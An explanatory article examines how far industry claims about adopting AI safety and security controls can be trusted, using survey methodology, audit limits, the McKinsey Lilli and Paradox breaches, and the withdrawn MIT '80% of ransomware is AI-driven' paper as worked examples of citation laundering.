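# How reliable are industry claims about the adoption of AI safety and security controls?

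## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) use measures called controls to limit the harm it can do. For example, they restrict who may use a system, keep records of what users ask it, filter its answers, or test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Security controls are meant to protect a system and its data from attackers, while safety controls are meant to prevent harm that the system itself might cause, through misuse or its own faults. The two overlap a good deal, and a login requirement can serve both purposes.

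An adoption claim states that an organisation, or some share of organisations, has a given control in place. Customers rely on such claims when they choose a supplier, as do insurers, investors and regulators, because few of them can inspect the systems themselves. Most adoption claims begin as self-reports, which are an organisation's own statements about its practice that nobody else has checked. Outsiders cannot tell a true self-report from a false one.

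### Three kinds of claim

Many adoption claims are statistics. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) and the Home Office, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24% of that group reported having cyber security practices to manage AI's risks. In the 2026 edition of IBM's yearly study of firms that have suffered a data breach, 40% of the firms applied access controls to AI models and data, as Emerging Europe reported in *Policy without control*. Such figures combine hundreds or thousands of self-reports. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers, more than half of whom said that their AI systems can act without routine review. She is unusually frank that managers were reporting on their own teams, so the figures reflect what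 they believe is running.

Vendors make a different kind of claim, about their own products and compliance with standards. A supplier might announce that it encrypts customer data, or that it has passed an audit. An attestation is an auditor's signed opinion on whether an organisation's statement about its controls is fair. A certification is a formal finding by an accredited body that an organisation meets a published standard. The international definition of attestation is broader. As reproduced in *Attestation*, from the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, it also allows a company to attest to its own conformity. Certification always comes from a third party, according to Gaia-X's *Certification*. When a vendor describes a control as "attested", it is therefore worth asking whether an auditor or the vendor itself made the attestation.

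The claims of frontier developers, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, are partly promises. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. A system card, published with a model, describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, meaning the controls built into or around it. California law requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*). The developer must also publish its assessments of catastrophic risk, and one that already does so in its system cards has met that duty, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

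These claims can mislead for different reasons. A survey statistic can be misleading even if every respondent was honest, because the wrong people answered. A vendor can hold a genuine certificate that covers a different part of its business from the one in question. A developer can test a model as promised but use a test too weak to find anything.

### Four meanings of "adopted"

Suppose a company says it has adopted access control for a chatbot that answers staff questions from internal documents. That claim could mean four things.

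It could mean that there is a written policy that only authorised staff may use the chatbot. The company can show this by producing the document.

The claim could mean the company has installed the control, so that staff who open the chatbot see a login page, for example. A demonstration or a check of the settings would show whether it has.

A company's claim to have adopted a control could mean that the control covers every relevant system. This is hard to show because people and programs can reach a chatbot by many routes besides the front page, including interfaces for other software, the database that stores past conversations, a forgotten test copy, or a contractor's account. One unprotected route refutes the claim. To prove it, the company needs a complete list of routes and evidence that the control protects each one.

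The claim could also mean that the control keeps out unauthorized people, even those who try hard to get in. To show this, someone has to try hard to get past the control, and try again when the system changes.

Practitioners have drawn these distinctions for a long time. Center for Internet Security's *How are CIS CSAT scoring categories defined?* (2022) describes a self-assessment tool in which an organisation scores "Policy Defined" separately from "Control Implemented". The implementation score can reflect coverage, thoroughness, or both, so a middling score could mean that a firm has fully protected half its machines or partly protected all of them. NIST, the US standards agency, sets a higher standard in *security control assessment*, where the assessor determines how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

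The choice of meaning can greatly change the reported level of adoption. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) surveyed 113 chief information security officers. Of their organisations, 66% had a stand-alone AI policy and 31% logged and monitored the prompts that users type. Only 23% periodically audited their inventory of AI tools, which is roughly what a claim of full coverage would need, and 16% used adversarial testing designed for AI, in which testers play the attacker. The sample is small, and the figures describe four different controls, not four stages of adopting one. Still, a writer could accurately cite this survey to report either that most companies "have AI governance" or that hardly any do.

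The same claim can be true in some of these senses and false in others. In March 2026 the technology news site The Stack reported that a security start-up, CodeWall, had broken into Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consultancy McKinsey. Twenty-two of the system's endpoints, the addresses at which software can reach it, required no login. CodeWall's founder said that McKinsey tested its systems rigorously, but that neither its own tools nor outside testers had caught the flaw in more than two years. A company in that position could, in good faith, tick "yes" beside "access controls for AI" in a survey, and the answer would be true in two of the four senses.

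The ambiguity can also lower a figure. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of over 300 security professionals, who most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had, and least often with products made specifically for AI security. A company that puts its chatbot behind the same login as its email has access control for the chatbot, but its security chief might well answer "no" to a question about dedicated AI controls.

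A developer's promise to test models before release can have the same four meanings. It may mean that the developer has a policy of testing, that it has tested this model, that it has tested every model (including any that only its own staff use), or that its tests are good enough to find a danger if there is one.

### Grades of evidence

The weakest evidence is a bare statement, such as McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), published after the Lilli break-in. In it, McKinsey makes the specific claims that it fixed the flaw within hours and that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that any unauthorised party had accessed client data. Someone with the right records could disprove those claims if they were false. McKinsey also describes its cybersecurity systems as "robust", and it is hard to think of any record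 that would contradict that. The finding on access doesn't conflict with CodeWall's claim that the data lay exposed, since data can be exposed without being accessed. A bare statement rules out almost nothing by itself, but it puts the speaker on record, which counts for more where false statements carry a penalty. California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

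A published document is better evidence. If the company publishes its access policy, or a developer publishes its safety framework, outsiders know that the document exists and can compare its fixed wording with later conduct. They still can't tell from the document whether anybody follows it.

An auditor's opinion partly closes that gap, because the auditor has seen something the public has not. Service companies commonly use a SOC 2 report. In a "type 2" report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed and whether they operated effectively, according to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). For the chatbot, this could rule out a login system that was documented but never put in place, but not failures in places the auditor did not look or failures that arose afterwards.

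The case of Paradox.ai, which makes recruiting chatbots, shows the limits of a past audit as evidence of current security. In February 2019 the company announced that it had passed a SOC 2 type 2 audit and an audit against ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that in 2025 two researchers got into its system through a test account with the password "123456". The breach exposed 64 million records, though Paradox said the researchers had viewed only five chats containing candidates' information. The company also said that the account had not been used since 2019 and that its annual security tests had missed it. Asked how it had passed the audits, Paradox answered that in 2019 it did not hold its contractors to the standards it applied internally. The auditors' opinions may still have been correct, but they were six years old, and no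 auditor had claimed that they described every account in 2025.

In an outside test, someone independent tries to defeat the control directly, for example by getting past a login. A successful break-in refutes the claim that the control works, even if the paperwork is in order, but an unsuccessful attempt rules out only the weaknesses that this tester would have found with the time and skill available. Lilli had passed outside tests before it failed one. The same limit applies to tests of AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. At the lowest level, a small team examines one system for a few weeks. The team can find basic failures in safeguards and dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but not abilities that take sophisticated effort to elicit or gaps between a company's documents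 and its practice. It takes the company's representations largely at face value.

Continuous inspection is the strongest grade. Inspectors with wide access watch a system as it changes, which matters because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. At their second level, auditors work for months, reproduce some of the company's own tests and can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. They could expect to catch most concealment only at the third level, with years of monitoring and the authority to examine anything. Only the fourth level aims to rule out deliberate, well-resourced deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that neither of the top two levels was yet feasible. An ordinary company can run automatic checks on its chatbot's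 logins continuously, but if it runs the checks and keeps the results itself, an outsider has only the company's bare statement.

The grade of evidence should fit what the claim means, so not every claim needs the highest grade. A published policy proves that a policy exists, but not that the login works. Many misleading claims offer evidence for something easy to prove, in wording that suggests something harder to prove.

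### Who gains from which error

A company that sells security tools gains if customers think few firms are protected. On the web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), the findings appear beside advice to secure AI agents' identities and strengthen data security, and IBM sells products for both. Emerging Europe points out this overlap and rightly adds that it does not make the data wrong. Sponsors are sometimes less visible. Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025) is an industry survey commissioned by Google, which sells AI and cloud services.

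A firm looking for customers gains from the opposite error, which is to make its controls look more complete than they are. It therefore has reason to advertise an audit without dwelling on what the audit left out. A frontier developer gains from appearing careful to regulators and the public as well as to buyers. Brundage and colleagues worry that, without outside checks, less cautious developers can make much the same claims as responsible ones at lower cost, so being careful no longer gives a developer an advantage.

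A publisher's interest in a figure is a reason to check it more closely, and it suggests where to look. It doesn't establish how large the error is, or even that there is one. A company that sells controls may publish a low adoption figure because adoption really is low.

Missing information also needs careful interpretation, since organisations have good reasons to keep some things private. A list of every route into a chatbot, with the protection on each, would help attackers. Developers withhold details of how someone might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons for the same reason. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, allows a developer to redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns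 permit, and keep the full version for five years. An omission is more credible when the developer gives a reason for it, but even an unexplained omission doesn't show that the control is missing.

A reader with a particular claim in hand can check it in roughly this order:

1. Find the study or document where the claim began, since a weak figure can gain authority as people repeat it unchecked.
2. See who answered the survey, and what group the percentage is a share of.
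3. Allow for respondents who were mistaken or made their employer look better than it is.
4. Read which systems and dates a certificate or audit covers.
5. Compare a developer's promises with what it later disclosed.
6. Look at independent ratings, and at the evidence the raters had.
7. Search for tests and incidents that contradict the claim.
8. Ask what access a person would need to find the claim false, and whether anyone independent has had it.

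## Tracing a figure back to its study

Most readers meet an adoption figure second-hand, in a news story, a sales presentation or somebody else's report. By then, several writers may have repeated it, each trusting the one before. In citation laundering, a weak figure gains authority as people repeat it without checking it, even if nobody lies.

### How a weak figure gains authority

In the UK government survey, 24% of businesses using or considering AI had practices to manage its risks. Only 31% of businesses were in that group, so about 7% of all businesses had such practices.

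A security vendor could turn this finding into a press release announcing that three in four businesses leave their AI unprotected, without mentioning that the figure covers only businesses with some interest in AI. A reporter might repeat the claim and attribute it to "government research", and a consultancy might then include it in an annual report, with a footnote to the news story. A year later, a salesperson might present a slide with the claim that 76% of businesses have no AI security, citing the consultancy but giving no link to the survey.

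In fact, under a quarter of all businesses had an interest in AI but reported no such practices, and some of those were only considering AI, so they had nothing to protect yet. But the slide looks better sourced than the press release. It cites a consultancy, which cited a newspaper, which cited the government, though nobody after the vendor had opened the survey.

Repetition also makes one finding look like many. Someone who searches for the 76% will find the press release, the news story, the annual report and perhaps a dozen blog posts, and may mistake them for independent confirmations even though they all rest on one survey. A chatbot's answer based on the same pages isn't independent confirmation either.

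### How to trace a figure

The remedy is to go back along the chain.

1. Find the earliest dated source. Follow the links, and where they run out, search for the number in its most exact form, since "80.83%" turns up fewer unrelated pages than "80%". If two pages share a mistake or an odd phrase, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third.
2. Open that source and read past the summary. The definitions and counts are often in a table or a footnote.
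3. Compare the wording, the base (the group of which the percentage is a share) and the date with those in the version you first saw.
4. See who wrote the study, who paid for it and what they sell, and whether they disclosed it.
5. Check whether the publisher has withdrawn or corrected the study. The publisher's current page may differ from the copy that everyone cited, and the Internet Archive keeps dated copies of many pages.
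6. Open one or two of the sources that the study itself relies on for its main claim.

If the citations lead back to a page that gives the figure without a source, the figure is only an unsupported claim by that page's publisher.

### The 80% of ransomware attacks

A 2025 paper shows the whole process unusually well because documents survive from nearly every step. Its figure is about what attackers do, not which controls companies have, but adoption figures can go wrong in the same way.

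*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (April 2025), examined records of about 2,800 ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. A working paper is a draft that researchers circulate before formal review. Two of its four authors worked at MIT Sloan, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and two at Safe Security, a company that sells software for measuring cyber risk. The paper reported that 80.83% of the recorded attacks in 2024 were "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI".

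That wording shows that the paper classed eight criminal groups as "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those groups. It doesn't describe any search for traces of AI in individual attacks. LockBit, the largest group, accounted for 815 events. If one member of LockBit had once used a chatbot to edit a ransom note, this method would have counted all 815 as AI-enabled.

The base of the percentage is even odder, because it appears to include only attacks by groups that the authors linked to AI and to leave out all other ransomware attacks. The eight groups' attacks add up to 2,272, which is 80.83% of 2,811. The paper does not explain where 2,811 comes from, but it is exactly the 2024 total for the ten groups in a later table, whose heading calls all ten "AI-associated". The two extra groups are Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199. If that heading were right, all 2,811 attacks would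 count as AI-linked and the percentage should have been 100%.

The dates don't match either. Siegel and colleagues gave 2,811 as the number of incidents for 2023 and 2024 together, but their table lists another 2,751 for 2023. Elsewhere they wrote that the ten groups account for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks, which is a different claim with nearly the same number.

The evidence that these groups used AI is in the footnotes, one for each group. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, which account for three quarters of the 2,272 attacks, the footnotes cite advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. None of the CISA advisories cited in the paper mentions AI, according to *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025). For Akira, with 314 attacks, the footnote cites a page whose title says experts warn that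 the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a forecast and can't show what Akira did in 2024. The most promising footnote is for Funksec, which the security firm Check Point described in a title as allegedly powered by AI, but Funksec accounts for only 74 attacks, about 3% of the total.

Anyone with the paper, a calculator and an hour could have found most of this, without knowing anything about ransomware.

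### How the claim spread

The claim became stronger within the paper itself. The subtitle called 80% of ransomware attacks "AI-driven" and the summary said that AI "drives" them, but an attack "attributed to" a group that uses AI was not necessarily carried out by AI. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, the research centre that published the paper, told its members in *Newsletter #59* (2025) that researchers had been "able to determine" that AI now powered 80% of ransomware attacks. MIT Sloan then published an article titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to the technology news site The Register, quoted in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*.

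News coverage then repeated the figure. On 11 September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that 80.83% of the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Red Sky Alliance's *AI & Ransomware Together* has almost the same sentences, with "driven" in place of "powered". Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) said that adversaries had used AI "80.8% of the time", which suggests that someone had checked each attack. A reader who saw all three articles might have taken them for separate confirmations of the figure.

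Headline writers also reversed the figure, as in TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, which predicted that this share would fall further. Play and Medusa, two groups that the paper's table lists as AI-associated, seem to have carried out the 20% of attacks that supposedly involved no AI.

Particle.news' *AI Now Powers 80% of Ransomware, MIT Sloan–Safe Security Study Finds* repeats the figure in a list, next to another company's finding that the number of ransomware victims had risen by 70%. The rise in victims has no bearing on whether the attackers used AI, but listing the two numbers together makes them look like evidence for the same claim.

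The paper's table of eight groups lists 189 attacks for ALPHV and 155 for BlackBasta, but the text just above it and the later, longer table reverse the two numbers. Sivesind gave 189 for ALPHV, so that figure must come from the shorter table, directly or through someone else. Nobody along the way had compared it with the longer table, where the problem with the base would also have been visible.

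### The objections and the withdrawal

Two well-known security researchers publicly criticized the paper in autumn 2025. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous" and said that it described almost every major ransomware group as using AI, without evidence. He added that this was untrue of many groups he monitored, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported. According to Gooding, he also disputed the claim that the group REvil used AI to set its ransom demands, pointing out that CISA had never said so and that REvil was active before the boom in generative AI.

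Marcus Hutchins objected to the paper's definition. As he read it, a group counted as using AI if it was known to use AI for anything at all, and the paper never explained how even that was known. He too said that he had tracked many of the groups named and that they did not use AI. He said several had stopped operating before 2023.

The objections about the missing definition and the CISA advisories are the strongest, because anyone can confirm them by reading the documents. Outsiders can't inspect Beaumont's or Hutchins's monitoring, just as they can't inspect the authors' reasons for calling a group AI-enabled. The objection about extinct groups doesn't directly affect the percentage, because all eight groups in the count have attacks recorded for 2024. The older names appear in a different part of the paper, which describes what AI-powered ransomware can do. They still show how loosely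 the authors used the term. In one place they credited Emotet and Ryuk, two older families of malicious software, with "AI-like features", a phrase that could cover almost any automated program.

Other evidence available in 2025 also cast doubt on the 80% figure. Gooding compared the figure with that year's threat report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the report, criminals were using AI for phishing emails, voice cloning and research on targets, but ransomware that itself used AI had appeared only in demonstrations. Verizon's yearly study of breaches found that attackers mostly got in with stolen passwords or through unpatched software. Neither report measured the share of ransomware groups that use AI for any purpose, but both were better evidence on whether AI was running the attacks, as the headlines claimed.

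The title page disclosed that two authors worked for Safe Security. Fewer readers would have known that the MIT centre is a consortium that companies pay to join, as Gooding explained. The paper recommended using AI to measure cyber risk, citing an article on Safe Security's website. Techzine reported that two MIT professors also sat on Safe Security's board and that the company was funding the collaboration. The paper contains no statement of interests. Such a statement might have led a reporter to look harder at the figure, though the calculations would have been wrong even if nobody had stood to gain.

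By 31 October MIT had taken the paper offline and put up a note in its place saying that the authors were updating it after "some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that they were working on a new version as fast as they could. He said the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware attacks was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare now. These points are reasonable, but they are hard to reconcile with a paper that had already given a measurement to two decimal places.

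MIT Sloan has kept its own article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, online, but has changed the title and removed references to the working paper. An editor's note discloses the removal but does not identify the disputed figure. At least one other website kept a copy of Church's original text, including its citation of the paper. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* points out that the same TechRadar reporter wrote both the story that spread the figure and the story that mocked it. In the second story, the reporter wrote that "several outlets" had cited the paper, without mentioning that TechRadar was one of them. The first story had no link to the second, so a reader who found it through a search engine would have had no warning.

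Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025), which covers the last quarter of that year, mentions neither the withdrawal nor a revised version. In January 2026 the centre and two partners won a €700,000 grant for a project, according to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #62* (2026). One aim of the project is to distinguish AI-driven threats from conventional ones, and the 80% figure would have required a method for doing so. Siegel and Zeijlemaker both took part in the project's launch.

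The withdrawal removed one piece of evidence that AI was common in ransomware, but it didn't show that AI was rare, and the facts may have changed since. In November 2026, Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, reported AI-automated attacks by a group called 3AM. A month earlier, a similar percentage had appeared in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. "Linked to" might mean that investigators found signs of AI in 84% of the attacks they examined or, again, that the groups responsible have used AI for something. The headline is unclear, so the 84% needs the same tracing as the 80% before anyone repeats it.

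### IBM's $6 million

Repeating a figure just once can distort it, even when no vendor stands to gain. On 29 July 2026 IBM reported two averages from its yearly study of data breaches. A trade magazine covered the study the same day and printed both numbers correctly, but misstated what they measured.

| Figure | What IBM reported | What the trade magazine reported |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million | Average cost of AI-enabled breaches | Global average cost of a breach |
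| $4.99 million | Average cost of all breaches | The previous year's average |

IBM's two numbers, both from the same edition of its study, compare the cost of one kind of breach with the cost of breaches in general. A reader of the magazine would wrongly conclude that the cost of a typical breach had risen by a fifth in one year.

This looks like a hasty mistake, and it is an easy one to make because annual reports so often set this year's average beside last year's. It is also easy to miss, because both numbers are genuine and someone who checks only that IBM published "$6 million" will find that it did. Catching the error requires checking the words around the number too. If a later writer cites the magazine and credits IBM, as writers commonly do, the error will be attributed to IBM, and only a reader who goes back to IBM's report will discover that IBM never made the claim.

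In the same way, a writer can quote an adoption percentage without naming the group it describes. IBM's figures on AI access controls, for example, describe firms that have suffered a breach, but a careless sentence can present them as figures about firms in general.

### When the citation is correct

Tracing a figure back to its study can show whether people have reported the study faithfully, but not whether the study is any good. Sivesind named the MIT working paper and both institutions behind it, and copied the totals of 2,811 and 2,272 accurately. An editor who checked those details against the paper would have passed them all, because the problem was in the method behind the numbers.

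Some accurate figures can't support the claims people use them to make. Gooding describes a survey of 1,100 security leaders, sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38% of chief information security officers ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. The survey measured their concerns and provided no evidence of actual attacks, but the trade publication CSO Online reported it under a headline saying that they were worried "with good reason". The article itself conceded that it did not give a full picture of how ransomware gangs use AI.

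The headline of Palmer (2026), *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, is more careful, because the word "say" makes clear that the figure is based on victims' reports. Even if the figure traces back perfectly to its survey, someone would still have to ask how the victims knew that AI had helped the attackers. A company can see that an email was persuasive or that the attackers moved fast, but it usually can't see which tools they used.

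An adoption figure can match its source and still be unreliable. Suppose a report says 60% of companies monitor their AI systems, and links to a real survey that contains that number and has been neither disputed nor withdrawn. The 60% may still come from a few dozen of a vendor's own customers, or from managers who assumed someone else was doing the monitoring.

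## Checking who was asked and what the percentage is a share of

The most useful pages of a survey report are usually the ones at the back that explain its methods. They should describe the population (the whole group the researchers want to know about) and how the researchers chose people from it. They should also give the sponsor, the exact questions, what each percentage is a share of and, where the method allows one, a margin of error. Without these details, a figure may still be right, but readers can't tell whether it applies to anyone except the people who answered.

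The UK government's survey of cyber security breaches publishes nearly all of this information. It is a good model for such surveys, though its AI figure is still easy to misread.

### A random sample of UK businesses

The survey's population is the roughly 1.42 million UK businesses with employees. The survey excludes sole traders, most public bodies and businesses with no IT or online presence. According to the technical report from DSIT and the Home Office, the polling company Ipsos drew businesses at random from a commercial database for the 2025/2026 edition and tried to contact 29,240 of them. Interviewers asked for the senior person with the most responsibility for cyber security, and called a business at least seven times before giving up on it. They completed 2,112 interviews, nearly all by telephone.

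This is a probability sample, so its margin of error can be calculated. If a share *p* of a simple random sample of *n* businesses gives a certain answer, the margin at the usual 95% level is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n* )

If Ipsos repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95% of the results would fall within this margin of the true share. The margin is widest when *p* is 50%, and halving it takes four times as many interviews.

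For an answer of 50% from 2,112 businesses, the formula gives a margin of error of 2.1 percentage points. DSIT and the Home Office publish a larger margin of 2.6 points because Ipsos did not take a simple random sample. It interviewed more medium and large businesses than their share of the population, to have enough to analyse, and then gave their answers less weight in the totals. As a result, the totals are only about as precise as they would be with 1,376 interviews from a simple random sample, and putting 1,376 into the formula gives the published 2.6 points.

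The margin of error doesn't account for the businesses that never answered. Only 7% of those Ipsos tried to contact completed an interview, or 13% after allowing for unusable and ineligible records. This adjusted rate was 27% in the 2020 survey. DSIT and the Home Office expect the effect on reliability to be negligible, but they acknowledge that organisations with more serious incidents may be less willing to take part. Weighting can correct for a shortage of respondents from the building trade, but it can't correct for businesses staying out because they are embarrassed about their security.

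### What the UK survey found about AI

In the main report, DSIT and the Home Office found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were in the process of adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Interviewers asked only these three groups, together 31% of businesses, whether their organisation had "specific cyber security practices or processes in place" for the risks of using AI, and 24% of them said yes.

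Taking 24% of 31% gives about 7% of all businesses, or very roughly 105,000. The margin of error is 1.4 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 6% and 9%.

Many readers will want to know what share of the businesses actually using AI have such practices. The 24% doesn't show this, because the group includes businesses that were only considering AI. Businesses with practices make up 7.4% of the total and adopters make up 21%, so if every business with practices had already adopted AI, they would be 7.4 ÷ 21, or about 35%, of adopters. The published percentages also allow for none of them having adopted AI, but that is hard to believe. If adopters are at least as likely to have practices as businesses still deciding, the share is between 24% and 35%, give or take a few points for sampling error.

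The 24% also has a wider margin of error than the survey's headline figures because fewer businesses answered the question. If the three groups make up 31% of the effective sample, they include about 427 businesses, and the margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

The wording of the question could push the figure up or down. A business that relies on its general security measures might say no because it has nothing "specific" to AI. A business could also say yes on the strength of a single rule against pasting customer records into ChatGPT. The question covers only cyber security, so a business that carefully tests its chatbot for harmful answers could truthfully say no.

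The questionnaire also shows that the main report overstates one of the answers. According to DSIT and the Home Office, another 38% of businesses in the group were "planning to implement" such practices within a year, but the answer those businesses chose was "No – but we *may* implement these in the next 12 months" (emphasis added). Adding the two figures to claim that 62% have AI practices or plan to have them would therefore count firms that said only that they might adopt them.

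The average also mostly reflects very small firms, since 81% of UK businesses with employees have fewer than ten. Adoption of at least some AI tools was much higher among larger firms, at 39% of medium businesses and 45% of large ones, but the survey's estimates for these firms are less precise. It reached only 155 large businesses, so the margin of error on the 45% is at least 8 percentage points.

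### Why the formula fails for volunteers

Many industry surveys don't draw a random sample. They use opt-in panels, whose members volunteered or joined for payment, or they invite a vendor's customers and contacts. The margin-of-error formula accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, not for differences between people who accept an invitation and people who ignore it.

Suppose 30% of firms have a certain control, and those firms are twice as likely as the others to answer a survey about it, perhaps because they are proud of it. The survey will then find that 46% of firms have the control. With 10,000 respondents, the margin-of-error formula gives 1 point, but the result is 16 points too high. Recruiting another 10,000 respondents in the same way would shrink the margin without reducing this bias.

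From 2012 to 2015, the UK government published results from a survey of this kind, which used a self-selecting online sample that leaned towards large businesses. DSIT and the Home Office now warn against comparing those results with the current series.

For such surveys, the formula shows only the least uncertainty a figure could have. If a difference between two results is small enough to be chance even in perfect random samples, it isn't worth explaining. A larger difference may still come from how the researchers recruited people.

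### IBM's 97%

For IBM's yearly study of data breaches, a research firm called the Ponemon Institute recruits organisations that have suffered a breach and interviews their staff. IBM pays for the study, analyses the data and publishes it. The organisations are neither a random sample nor an ordinary opt-in panel. The 2025 edition covered 600 organisations and 3,470 interviews, or nearly six interviews per organisation, which is a strength because many surveys rely on one person at each organisation.

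IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* says that its sampling methods "weren't scientific", so margins of error can't be applied to the results. The study did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that took part. The report also says that the sample probably leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes.

One of the main findings was that 97% of a certain group lacked proper AI access controls. The group was the organisations that had suffered a breach of their own AI models or applications. They were 13% of the 600, or about 78, and 97% of 78 is 76. In other words, all but two lacked proper controls. (Because IBM rounded the 13%, there may have been anywhere from 75 to about 80 organisations in the group, but the 97% still works out at all but two.)

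The headline of IBM's (2025) press release correctly gives the 97% as a share of organisations that had suffered an AI-related breach. But a caption in the full report's key findings describes it as the share of organisations that had suffered such a breach "and lacked proper AI access controls". Quoting that caption exactly would mislead readers, because it literally means that nearly every organisation in the study had both problems, when about 13% did.

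For the next edition, IBM (2026) announced only that "more than 20%" of 602 organisations had reported a breach targeting their AI. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* gives the full report's figure as 21%, or about 126 organisations. Of these, 92% lacked proper access controls, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
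|---|---|---|
| Organisations in the study | 600 | 602 |
| Those with a breach of their AI | about 78 (13%) | about 126 (21%) |
| Of these, lacked proper AI access controls | about 76 (97%) | about 116 (92%) |
| Of these, had them | about 2 | about 10 |
| 95% interval, if the samples were random | 91% to 99% | 86% to 96% |

The simple formula doesn't work well for percentages this close to 100. For 2025, it gives an impossible upper limit of 100.9%. The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, a standard alternative that can't go above 100%.

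The share without controls fell by 5 points between the two editions, but this is weak evidence that AI security improved. The intervals overlap a good deal, and the whole change is the difference between 2 organisations in 78 and 10 in 126. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of 0.14, or about one in seven, of seeing a gap at least this large if nothing had really changed. Researchers usually want less than one in twenty before they treat a difference as more than luck. Ponemon also recruits different organisations each year, so even a convincing result wouldn't show that any organisation had improved.

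The same caution applies to bad news. ComplexDiscovery reported that AI governance "lost ground" because the share of organisations with an AI governance policy in place fell from 37% to 32%. In random samples of this size, chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in fifteen. The rise in AI breaches from 13% to 21% is much too large to be chance, though a change in who agreed to take part could explain some of it.

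### Why breached firms can't stand for all firms

Even a perfect survey of organisations with an AI breach couldn't show how common access controls are in general. Take 1,000 firms, of which 100 suffer an AI breach, and suppose that 97 of the 100 lacked access controls. That result fits two very different worlds:

- **Controls make no difference.** Every firm has a 10% chance of a breach. Then the breached firms are typical, and 970 of the 1,000 firms lack controls.
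- **Controls work very well.** Half the firms have them. Of those 500, only 3 suffer a breach, against 97 of the 500 without.

The 97% figure is the same in both cases, but the share of all firms without controls is 97% in one and 50% in the other. To tell the two cases apart, you would need to know how many firms without a breach have controls.

The 2026 study provides a partial answer. IBM reported that 40% of all 602 organisations in the study, or about 241, used access controls on AI models and data. If about 10 of those were among the 126 that reported an AI breach, the other 231 were among the 476 that did not. So about 49% of organisations without a reported AI breach had access controls, compared with 8% of those with one.

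The two figures may not measure the same thing, which would make them weaker evidence that access controls work than they seem, though the controls may still work. The 40% had access controls of some kind, while the 8% had "proper" ones, which ComplexDiscovery explains as access based on a person's role plus multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) on the models themselves. Someone whose AI has just been breached is also likely to doubt that the controls were proper.

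A salesperson could use the same study to claim that 92% of organisations lack AI access controls or that 60% do. The 92% figure applies only to organisations whose AI had been breached. The 60% figure is better, but it covers only organisations that had suffered some kind of data breach, so it doesn't give a rate for companies in general. It could be too high or too low for them, because breached firms may have weaker security than average, while the firms that Ponemon recruits may have stronger security.

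### Bases that change from page to page

The group that a percentage describes can change within a report without much warning. In the 2025 edition, 34% of organisations with an AI governance policy ran regular audits for unapproved AI, a base given in small print above the chart. Only 37% of the sample had such a policy, so the 34% is about 13% of all 600 organisations. Similarly, the 22% that used adversarial testing were about 8% of the whole sample.

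For 2026, ComplexDiscovery reports that 29% of the whole sample run such audits. But if IBM kept the base it used in 2025, the share would be about 9%. It is worth checking the label on IBM's chart to see which base it used before quoting the 29%.

Elsewhere in the 2025 report, IBM wrote that 87% of organisations had no governance policies or processes to mitigate AI risk. A few pages earlier, it had put the share without AI governance policies at 63%, and it doesn't explain the difference. The share of organisations that did not report an AI breach is also 87%, which may be a coincidence. It is better not to use a figure that contradicts another in the same report.

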